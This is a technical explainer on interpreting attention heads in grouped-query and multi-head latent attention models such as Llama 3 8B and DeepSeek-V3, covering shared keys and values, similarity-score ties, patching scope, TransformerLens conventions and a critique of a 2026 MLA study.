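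W_K(g) reads a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and W_V(g) reads a second one, which may overlap with the first. If a token's normalized vector changes only outside the key subspace, the attention scores it receives from later tokens stay the same in all four heads. If it changes only outside the value subspace, all four heads still copy the same information from that token.

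Together, the layer's eight value heads read at most 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream, so attention in that layer can't move information from the other 3,072 to another position. In Llama 2 7B, the 32 separate value heads in each layer can together read the entire stream.

The four OV circuits of a group differ only in their output matrices. In the token table W_U W_O(h) W_V(g) W_E, the product W_V(g) W_E is the same for all four heads, so each head's OV circuit gives the same output for any two tokens with the same value vector. The heads can still use the same value in opposite ways. If the value vector for "Paris" has a 1 in some coordinate, one head can use it to raise the logit for "Paris" while another uses it to lower that logit.

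*BELT* (2026), a paper on compressing the key-value cache, writes a group's output as a sum over heads with a common value matrix and separate output matrices. If two heads in a group have the same attention pattern, the sum simplifies:

`W_O(1) W_V(g) z + W_O(2) W_V(g) z = (W_O(1) + W_O(2)) W_V(g) z`

Here z is the attention-weighted average of the normalized stream vectors. The two heads then act as one head with a rank of at most 128, whereas two such heads with separate value matrices could reach a combined rank of 256.

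Llama 3 8B has 1,024 query heads, each with its own attention pattern, but only 256 sets of keys and values, so its number of heads depends on which of these one counts. Ten query heads from different groups are 1% of the query heads but use 4% of the value heads.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that GQA greatly simplifies research on keys and values, since a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads but only 4 key-value heads to examine. But sharing makes it harder to change one head without affecting others. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) selects query heads for fine-tuning and then adapts the value heads they use. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selecting one query head from each group is enough to change the values for all 28.

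### Similarity scores that reflect the grouping

Researchers often compare heads by the similarity of their weights. Heads in the same group share key and value weights by design, so those weights get the maximum score on any sensible similarity measure.

The projection kernel, for example, measures how far the subspaces of two heads overlap by summing the squared cosines of the angles between matched directions. For heads of dimension 128, the maximum score is 128. Two random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream score about 4, but the key matrices of two heads in the same group always score 128.

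In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested several measures of similarity between attention heads on BLOOM-560M, which has ordinary attention, and on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where 14 query heads share 2 key-value heads. They ranked all pairs of heads by similarity and checked whether pairs with the same known function came first. They scored each measure by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Linear CKA is an older similarity measure.

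| Weights compared | Projection kernel, BLOOM | Projection kernel, Qwen2 | Linear CKA, BLOOM | Linear CKA, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Keys | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Values | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Outputs | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

CKA seems to work on Qwen2's keys and values but almost nowhere else. The published lists of heads suggest that this is because heads that share keys and values tie with each other. Each of Qwen2-0.5B's 24 layers has two groups of seven query heads, so 1,008 pairs of heads have identical keys and tie for the highest similarity score. These include 10 of the 36 pairs of induction heads, so recall jumps from 0 to 28% while precision falls to 1%. Connecting those points with a straight line, starting from a precision of 1, adds 0.14 to the area under the precision-recall curve. The reported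 scores for induction heads are between 0.141 and 0.145.

The same calculation fits the other kinds of head:

| Function | Pairs in the same group | Score expected from ties alone | Reported scores for keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 1 of 10 | 0.050 | 0.050–0.051 |
| Induction heads | 10 of 36 | 0.140 | 0.141–0.145 |
| Name movers | 2 of 15 | 0.067 | 0.067–0.070 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1 of 28 | 0.018 | 0.018–0.020 |
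| Previous-token heads | 0 of 45 | 0 | 0.000–0.001 |
| Negative name movers | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.000–0.001 |

The reported range covers the projection kernel, CKA and a third similarity measure. For keys and values, these scores therefore mostly reflect which heads share a group, plus an artifact of how the area is calculated. Without the straight line, induction heads would score about 0.003 because of the ties.

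Yamagiwa and colleagues don't discuss this effect on the classification scores, but they list their assumption that each head has separate weights as a limitation. They also left Qwen2 out of their search for hub heads because its repeated weights produced many ties.

A better comparison within a group uses only the query and output matrices. Sharing values makes the output matrices easier to compare. The coordinates of a GPT-2 head's values are as arbitrary as those of its keys, because W_O can undo any invertible change to W_V. In a group, all four output matrices have to undo the same change, so their columns always refer to the same value coordinates. Subtracting one output matrix from another is therefore meaningful within a group but not between groups.

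Scores for connections between layers also repeat. A score that compares an earlier head's output matrix with a later head's key matrix, as the projection kernel does, is the same for all four later heads in a group. A list of the 20 strongest connections might then contain only five different ones.

The original composition score also multiplies in W_Q, so it can distinguish the four heads. Suppose that, ignoring rotation, an earlier head's output produces the key (1, 0). If one of the four heads has queries that are always multiples of (1, 0), it responds to this key, while another whose queries are always multiples of (0, 1) doesn't. The projection kernel gives both heads the same score, but the composition score is zero for the second.

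### What an intervention changes

A head's query, attention pattern and output belong to that head alone. Its key and value belong to the whole group. In Llama 3 8B, interventions therefore have the following reach:

| Change | Query heads affected directly |
|---|---|
| Replace one head's query | 1 |
| Replace one head's attention pattern | 1 |
| Replace one head's output | 1 |
| Replace a key or a value | 4 |
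| Edit W_Q(h) or W_O(h) | 1 |
| Edit W_K(g) or W_V(g) | 4 |
| Replace the vector that enters the attention layer | 32 |

Deleting a token from the key-value cache affects the same heads as replacing its key and value. To hide a token from only one head, a researcher has to mask that head's attention to it.

A value patch shows how a claim about one head can go wrong. Suppose a researcher replaces the value at "France" in a group of four heads. Each head's effect on the answer is its attention to "France" multiplied by what its output matrix makes of the change:

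| Query head | Attention to "France" | Effect per unit of attention | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 27 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Group | | | 1.4 |

If the researcher credits head 24 with the whole result, the estimate is 3.5 times too high. The researcher can also underestimate a head's effect, because effects within a group can cancel. The group effect can be zero even when individual heads use the value.

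Patching each head's output separately gives the effect of a value patch through each head. In this example, these effects add up to the group's effect because the table covers only the direct path to the logits and treats the final norm as fixed. A key patch's effect is harder to divide among the heads because the patch changes four attention patterns, each through its own softmax.

Patching only one head can also miss a head that matters. *A Implies B* (2024) describes such a case in Mistral 7B, which, like Llama 3 8B, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer. The prompts gave rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", followed by facts and a question. The researchers changed the variable in the question and patched activations from the changed prompt into the original run.

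In layer 9, patching single heads had only a small effect, but patching the outputs of heads 24 to 27 together had a large one. This is probably because the other heads in the group do a similar job and outweigh the patched one. The researchers then added heads 25 and 26 to the circuit, partly because of their attention patterns. Backup heads cause the same problem in GPT-2, but GPT-2's design doesn't indicate which heads to patch together.

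In Gemma 2 9B, two query heads share each key head, so a key patch always reaches both. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules, key head 6 in layer 23 was among those with a strong effect, which *A Implies B* attributes to query head 12. When they swapped the truth values instead, the same key head mattered again, but the paper attributes the effect to query head 13. Both attributions may be right, because the two tests patched keys in different parts of the prompt and the two query heads may respond to different information. But the key patches can't show which query head is responsible, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the heads' attention patterns.

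### Per-head copies in software

Libraries often hide the sharing. In TransformerLens, the attribute `W_K` has one matrix for every query head, even in a grouped-query model. According to the documentation for `transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention`, the library stores one matrix per key-value head and expands it when the user reads the attribute. For Llama 3 8B, `W_K` therefore has 32 matrices per layer, but only 8 are distinct.

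Heads 4 to 7 share one key matrix, but the expanded copy shows a separate matrix for each head, which makes it look possible to edit head 5's alone. Writing to the copy would normally leave the stored matrix unchanged, so the edit would have no effect. A researcher could mistake the lack of effect for evidence that head 5 doesn't matter.

Recorded activations follow a different convention. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* records keys with one entry per key-value head by default, and queries with one entry per query head. With four query heads per key-value head, index 5 refers to query head 5 in the query array, but to the key shared by query heads 20 to 23 in the key array. A loop that patches "head 5" in both arrays changes unrelated parts of the model without raising an error.

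TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* lists a model setting, `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, that gives each query head its own copy of the recorded keys and values. The indices then match, and a researcher can change one copy without changing the other three. No edit to the shared weights could produce that state, but it is still a valid way to measure how much a change in the key matters through one head. For instance, it would show which of the two Gemma heads depends on the patched keys.

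The copies also make attribution patching more informative. The gradient at a shared key is the sum of the gradients at its four copies, so the estimated effect of patching the key is exactly the sum of separate estimates for the four heads.

All this applies to the older loader, which TransformerLens removed in version 4.0.0 in September 2026, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note. With any library, it helps to check how many heads the recorded keys have. For Llama 3 8B, a count of 8 means the recording holds the shared keys, and 32 means it holds copies of them.

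Changing attention patterns head by head doesn't require this caution, because each query head already has its own attention weights in the original model. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) makes such changes in Qwen models with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. The code copies each value head four times so that the array sizes match, then multiplies the copies by the altered attention weights, leaving the values themselves unchanged.

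### Specialized heads in grouped models

Sharing keys and values doesn't stop heads from specializing. In Mistral 7B, *A Implies B* found 14 heads with four roles. Some locate the rule the question asks about, some move that information to the end of the prompt, some process the facts, and some choose the answer.

To test whether these heads are sufficient, the researchers let them run normally and fixed the output of every other head at its value from the changed prompt. The model kept 98% of its usual preference for the right answer over the alternative. When all heads were fixed, it preferred the alternative as strongly as it usually prefers the right answer. In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 13 heads preserved 94% of the preference. The MLPs ran normally in both tests, so the results show that few heads need to carry the information, but not that those heads are sufficient without the MLPs.

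Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied how models answer questions from a supplied text. They replaced head outputs with those from a corrupted text and question until the probability of the original answer fell below 5%. This took about 10 heads when the model answered from the text and more than 30 when it answered from memory. They report this pattern for Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 and Vicuna 7B. Vicuna 7B has separate keys and values for every head, so small circuits for reading from a text aren't limited to models whose heads share them.

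*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each head in Qwen3-1.7B contributed to the correct logit in a long-context retrieval task. Only a few heads in a layer contributed much, and many contributed almost nothing. The paper then kept ordinary attention for the important heads and replaced the rest with a more efficient mechanism. After retraining, a model with seven efficient heads for every ordinary one did as well on long texts as a model with three efficient layers for every ordinary one. This supports the choice of heads, although the retraining may have moved some functions elsewhere.

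### Are heads in the same group more alike?

The head list for Mistral 7B allows a rough check. Its 14 heads include seven pairs in which both heads are in the same layer, and four of those pairs also share a group. If the heads were placed at random within their layers, about 0.7 pairs would share a group on average. Both heads in each of the four pairs have the same role.

One of these pairs is in layer 9, where the researchers found the heads by patching a whole group, so it arguably shouldn't count. Excluding it leaves three of six pairs, compared with an expected 0.6. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that heads with the same keys tend to search for the same things.

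In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the 13 circuit heads all belong to different groups, so each has a partner with the same keys and values that isn't part of the circuit. But only three pairs of circuit heads are in the same layer, so we would expect just 0.2 pairs to share a group by chance. Some of the partners may also matter, since patching one head at a time missed relevant heads in Mistral.

*ProxyAttn* (2025) uses a few representative heads to estimate which parts of a long text the other heads need. In a Llama model, one representative was enough for all 32 heads. A Qwen model with seven queries per key needed about four. *ProxyAttn* suggests that the larger groups may be the reason, but the two models also differ in training and in many other ways.

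There seems to be no controlled study of whether GQA changes what heads do. One way to test this would be to train two models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values, then compare their circuits. Comparing an existing model with a version converted to GQA would take less compute, because both start from the same weights. Ainslie and colleagues had such a pair but compared only quality and speed.

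The conversion method could affect the answer. Ainslie and colleagues average the heads within each group, whereas *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) first searches for the grouping with the most similar keys or values and then aligns the heads in each group. Because this second method groups similar heads from the start, their similarity afterwards would be weak evidence about the effect of sharing.

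## Latent attention and the compressed vector all heads read

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) gives every head its own keys and values, unlike grouped-query attention, but computes them all from one short vector per token, called the latent. DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2 and kept it in DeepSeek-V3.

### From the stream to the heads

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and its residual stream has 7,168 coordinates. The table follows the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In the table, x is the vector that enters the attention layer after the input norm, and h is the head. D marks matrices that compress ("down"), and U marks matrices that expand ("up").

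| Step | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | c_j = norm(W_DKV x_j) | 7,168 → 512 |
| Content key | k_j(h) = W_UK(h) c_j | 512 → 128 per head |
| Value | v_j(h) = W_UV(h) c_j | 512 → 128 per head |
| Rotary key | r_j = R_j W_KR x_j | 7,168 → 64, one for all heads |
| Query latent | a_i = norm(W_DQ x_i) | 7,168 → 1,536 |
| Content query | q_i(h) = W_UQ(h) a_i | 1,536 → 128 per head |
| Rotary query | p_i(h) = R_i W_QR(h) a_i | 1,536 → 64 per head |

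The cache holds only c_j and r_j, which together take 576 numbers per token and layer. Separate keys and values for 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers, 57 times as many. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) reports the same proportions for DeepSeek-V2, with a latent four times as long as a head's content key and a rotary key half as long as the content key.

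The two norms are easy to miss because the technical report leaves them out of its equations and mentions them in one sentence among the hyperparameters, along with constant scaling factors at the same places. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) writes out both the norm and the scaling factor for the queries. Its scaling factor is the square root of the ratio of the stream's width to the latent's, which would be about 2.2 for DeepSeek-V3's queries. You can fold this constant into the next matrix, but not the norm's scale factor.

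### The matrices an analyst can still write

A head's score is the sum of a content term and a position term:

`score(i, j) = (q_i(h) · k_j(h) + p_i(h) · r_j) / √192`

Substituting the formulas from the table, and folding the gains of the latent norms into the matrices that follow them, gives:

`content term = x_iᵀ M_h x_j / (s_Q(i) · s_C(j))`

`position term = x_iᵀ P_h(Δ) x_j / s_Q(i)`

`M_h = W_DQᵀ W_UQ(h)ᵀ W_UK(h) W_DKV`

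`P_h(Δ) = W_DQᵀ W_QR(h)ᵀ R_(−Δ) W_KR`

Here s_Q(i) = rms(W_DQ x_i) and s_C(j) = rms(W_DKV x_j) are the scale factors of the two latent norms. M_h is the same at every distance, so methods developed for GPT-2, such as token tables and singular vectors, apply to it directly. P_h changes with distance, but it involves only 32 rotating pairs.

*Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) derives both products without the latent norms. The derivation explains why DeepSeek separates the content term from the rotated term. A program can multiply out the content matrix in advance, but not the rotated matrix, because the rotated matrix differs for each of up to 128,000 distances.

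As with QK-norm in Qwen3, only the key token's factor can change which token scores highest. In DeepSeek-V3, that factor, s_C, divides the content term but not the position term. For example, take two key tokens and set s_Q to 1:

| Token | Content before division | s_C | Content term | Position term | Sum | Sum without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

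The head attends more to A, but an analyst who leaves out s_C would conclude that it attends more to B. M_h is reliable for comparing features within one key token, but comparing two key tokens also requires their scale factors.

The values have the same limitation, since they come from the same normalized latent:

`output from token j = A_ij · W_O(h) W_UV(h) W_DKV x_j / s_C(j)`

In DeepSeek-V3, one number per token, s_C, scales the content keys and the values of all 128 heads, whereas QK-norm does not scale the values. Splitting a head's output further, into contributions from the earlier components that make up x_j, requires freezing s_C, which introduces the same errors as freezing the final norm.

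Normalizing the latent also limits how an attention sink can form. In Llama, W_V can give a sink token a short value vector by mapping the direction of its spike nearly to zero. If W_DKV does the same in DeepSeek-V3, the normalization scales the small result back up to full length, so the value vectors can be short only if the matrices W_UV(h) shrink the normalized latent.

A layer's content keys and values all depend on the same 512 dimensions of the residual stream, so the layer can copy from only about 7% of the stream, compared with up to 25% in Llama 3 8B. The rotary key reads up to 64 more dimensions, but these affect where the heads attend, not what they copy.

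This overlap also distorts similarity scores between heads. The projection kernel has a maximum score of 128. The key matrices of two unrelated heads would score about 2 if each read a random part of the stream, but about 32 if both read random parts of the same 512 dimensions and W_DKV weighted these about equally. A score of 30 would therefore be strong evidence of similarity in a model of the same width with ordinary attention, but no evidence of it in DeepSeek-V3.

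### Keys and values that the program never computes

A program can carry out the same attention in two ways, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result:

`q · (W_UK c) = (W_UKᵀ q) · c`

`Σ_j A_ij (W_UV c_j) = W_UV (Σ_j A_ij c_j)`

The left side expands every latent into a key and a value for each head, so 10,000 earlier tokens and 128 heads produce 1.28 million keys per layer. The right side instead converts the 128 queries, compares them directly with the latents, and averages the latents before applying W_UV.

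Optimized programs use the right side, so they never compute the content keys and values of individual heads, as Wang and Kantarcioglu point out. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a paper on automatically written GPU code, gives a formula for DeepSeek-V3.2 that contains converted queries, latents and rotary keys, but no keys or values for individual heads.

Each program's developers choose between these methods. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) compares storing the merged matrices with recomputing them, and finds that recomputing requires more computation but less memory access. For one head of DeepSeek-V3, the merged product of W_UQ and W_UK has 786,432 entries, while the two separate matrices together have 262,144.

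Interpretability software reads and changes activations through hooks, which are functions that run whenever the model computes a particular quantity. A hook can't capture a key that the program never computes, but one can still easily get the exact content key by recording the latent c_j and multiplying it by W_UK(h).

Changing one head's key takes more work. The simplest way is to run a version of the model that expands the latents. Another is to edit the scores, because adding a vector δ to the content key adds q · δ / √192 to that head's score for the token. Similarly, adding δ to a value adds A_ij W_O(h) δ to the head's output. Both edits are exact, but the score edit requires access to the scores, which fast attention code often doesn't store either.

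An edit to the latent itself reaches every head:

| Change in DeepSeek-V3 | Heads affected directly |
|---|---|
| One head's query, attention pattern or output | 1 |
| W_UK(h) or W_UV(h) | 1 |
| One head's expanded key or value, if the program computes it | 1 |
| The latent of one token | 128 (keys and values) |
| The rotary key of one token | 128 (scores only) |
| W_DKV | 128 (keys and values) |

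In general, any change to the latent affects more than one head. To affect only one, it would have to leave the keys and values of the other 127 heads unchanged. Those heads have 254 key and value matrices, and each reads up to 128 of the latent's 512 dimensions, so as few as four matrices can cover all 512.

Editing one head's key weights is therefore easier than in Llama 3 8B. The edit also doesn't affect the other heads through the norm, as it would in OLMo 2, because the latent is normalized before W_UK is applied.

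In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small separate network called the lightning indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the heads attend only to the highest-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that this selection is built on the merged form, in which all query heads share each latent. One can use the head matrices M_h and P_h to predict how a head divides its attention among the selected tokens, but not which tokens the indexer selects. A token's attention weight may be zero simply because the indexer left it out.

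### Examining content and position separately

In Llama, splitting a head's score into content and position requires a somewhat arbitrary cutoff between slowly and quickly rotating pairs of dimensions. In DeepSeek's design, the score is already the sum of a content term and a position term, so a researcher can remove one and see how the attention pattern changes. Without the position term, a head that finds the previous token by position should lose its pattern, while a head that matches meanings should mostly keep it.

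The names "content" and "position" are only approximate. The model computes the rotary key from x_j, so the key can carry information about the token. Slowly rotating pairs could match that information at almost any distance. The latent can also contain positional information that earlier layers wrote to the stream, so a head might still favour nearby tokens after a researcher removes the position term.

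Extending the context also affects the two terms differently. DeepSeek extended V3's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which adjusts the rotation speeds, and applied it only to the rotary key. Computing the position term therefore requires the adjusted speeds, while the formula for M_h stays the same.

The latent is also a convenient place to probe, since everything a layer's heads can copy from a token passes through these 512 numbers. But a failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is absent, because the latent may encode it nonlinearly.

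### The July 2026 study

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) describe *Through the Bottleneck* as the first interpretability study of MLA. Their 114-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 8 heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional latent. They pretrained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They analysed only the fine-tuned version.

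S and colleagues first measured how many singular directions of W_DKV hold 99% of its energy, the sum of the squared singular values. The layers needed 59 of 128 on average, from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. Only 17 directions were needed for 90% of the energy. They conclude that the latent is larger than necessary and estimate that smaller latents in some layers could save another 30% of the cache.

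The energy of one matrix is weak evidence for this conclusion. A direction with a tenth of the strength of another has 1% of the other's energy, but W_UK or W_UV can multiply it by ten and restore its influence. Deleting the weak directions and measuring the loss would test the conclusion directly, but S and colleagues leave this for future work.

S and colleagues then classified all 192 heads using 50 passages of 64 tokens. The five heads they counted as induction heads were all in layer 12 and had induction scores of only 0.19–0.25, whereas the strongest previous-token head scored 0.97 on the previous-token measure. They suggest that the shared latent makes induction heads more likely to cluster in one layer, because the heads' keys and values come from the same compressed vector.

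That explanation is doubtful. In ordinary attention, a head's keys and values also come from one vector, x_j. Each layer of an MLA model has its own latent, so an induction head in layer 14 would have a common source for its keys and values, just as one in layer 12 does. S and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model and had no matching model with ordinary attention. Layer 12 may simply be where induction heads formed in this training run.

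They then trained linear probes on the latent and, for comparison, on the residual stream. The results for layer 12 were:

| Property | Classes | Accuracy from latent | Accuracy from stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Token identity | 32,768 | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 16 | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 32,768 | 19.7% | 40.1% |

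The probe predicted position from the latent correctly 3.5 times as often as guessing would, since chance is 6.25%. S and colleagues call this accuracy "barely above chance" and conclude that the latent keeps content and discards position, though the gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be noise. With 2,560 test tokens, the standard error at chance level would be about 0.5 points if the tokens were independent. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

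A linear probe can read little positional information from the stream, and the latent retains about half of it, measured as accuracy above chance. The latent retains about the same share of the accuracy for the next token. It loses some information of nearly every kind, which is unsurprising for a vector a quarter as long as the stream. A random projection of the stream to 128 coordinates would show how much of the loss comes from length alone.

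The result for characters may also be less impressive than it looks. If only about 4.5% of the tokens were characters, always answering "no" would score 95.5%. The results don't include this share, but always answering "no" would also explain why the accuracies are identical for the latent and the stream, and nearly equal in every layer tested.

To find the most important layers, S and colleagues added noise to the embeddings at positions 1 to 3. They measured how much each layer's latents changed and multiplied that change by the drop in the correct token's probability. Layer 15 had the highest score, and because W_DKV also has its highest effective rank there, they call the layer a "semantic hub".

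The probability drop is one number for the whole run, so it is the same for every layer. The score therefore orders layers by how much the noise changed their latents, not by how much those changes affected the answer. S and colleagues acknowledge that the score is correlational. Layer 7 had a rank of 85, close to the maximum, but one of the lowest scores, which is also evidence against a general link between rank and importance. Activation patching of one layer's latents would measure that layer's importance directly.

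It is also unclear whether the model uses DeepSeek's design. Its equations give each head its own matrix for the rotary key, whereas all heads share one in DeepSeek's models. The stated cache saving of 81% doesn't settle the question, because it falls between the savings expected from the two designs. Compared with ordinary heads of dimension 64, one shared rotary key would save 86% and eight separate keys would save 75%.

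The difference could affect the results. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective* (2025) compares ordinary attention with two versions of MLA in a 12-layer model of about 130 million parameters. With ordinary attention, and with MLA without the separate rotary key, a few dominant directions accounted for about 70% of the spectral energy. Sharing a rotary key across heads removed these directions. This comparison includes the ordinary-attention model that S and colleagues lack, but it covers only the spectrum of the weights, not what the heads do.

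There seems to be no comparable study of the heads in DeepSeek-V2 or V3. Studies with "DeepSeek" in the title often cover other architectures. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), for example, identifies induction heads in three "distilled DeepSeek R1" models. These are Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's output, so they use grouped-query attention, not latent attention.

### Rewriting a grouped-query model in latent form

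A model can be written in MLA form even if it wasn't trained with MLA. Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) prove in *TransMLA* that, if RoPE is left out, MLA can represent any grouped-query layer with the same cache size. The simplest construction joins the keys of all groups into one long vector and pads each query with zeros in the other groups' positions.

For example, suppose a layer has two key heads, and a token's keys are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The joint vector is (1, 0, 0, 2). The query (3, 1) from a head in the second group becomes (0, 0, 3, 1), and the score is 2 in both forms.

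Qwen2.5 7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads of dimension 128 in each layer. After conversion to latent attention, each layer still caches 512 numbers per token for the keys and 512 for the values. Each query head gets its own matrix for expanding the latent. The seven query heads that shared a key-value head start with identical matrices, but training can make them different. A grouped-query layer can't represent those differences, so the conversion doesn't work in reverse.

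The number of key heads therefore depends on how the layer is written. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives a form in which all heads use the same latent and only the query matrix differs between them. The same Qwen layer can have 4 key heads, 28 or one, with no change in its output. The 28 attention patterns and the products W_QK(h) and W_OV(h) are the same in every version. Rewriting the layer doesn't affect a claim such as "query head 9 attends to names", but "key head 2" may no longer exist as a unit.

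Models that compute the same function in different coordinates may still learn differently when trained further, though the evidence is limited to a few fine-tuning runs. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the keys and values of the original and converted Qwen models and report better results for the converted ones, especially in mathematics and code. When they started from a plain identity map instead of a factorization by singular vectors, the model scored 82.11% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 81.96% for the original.

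Converting a model to DeepSeek's actual format isn't exact. Llama and Qwen rotate every coordinate of their keys, whereas DeepSeek rotates only a small separate part, so the conversion has to remove most of the rotation. Ji and colleagues kept the rotation only for the pairs with the longest queries and keys in each head and compressed the rest with a singular value decomposition. They then fine-tuned the models on 0.3–0.6% as much data as the original training used. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks:

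| Model | Original attention | Unconverted | Cache 69% smaller | Cache 81% smaller | Cache 88% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | grouped-query | 44.3 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 41.0 |
| SmolLM 360M | grouped-query | 49.6 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | separate heads | 55.9 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | separate heads | 60.2 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.0 |

In a later paper also called *TransMLA*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) cut Llama 2 7B's cache by 93%, and the model needed 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning to reach comparable performance. Individual heads may still function differently than before, even if benchmark scores are similar.

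These conversions could supply part of the comparison missing from the July 2026 study. A researcher could locate the induction heads in a model before and after conversion and check whether they move into a single layer. If they don't, they might still gather in one layer in models trained with MLA from the start, since brief fine-tuning may not rearrange circuits that have already formed.
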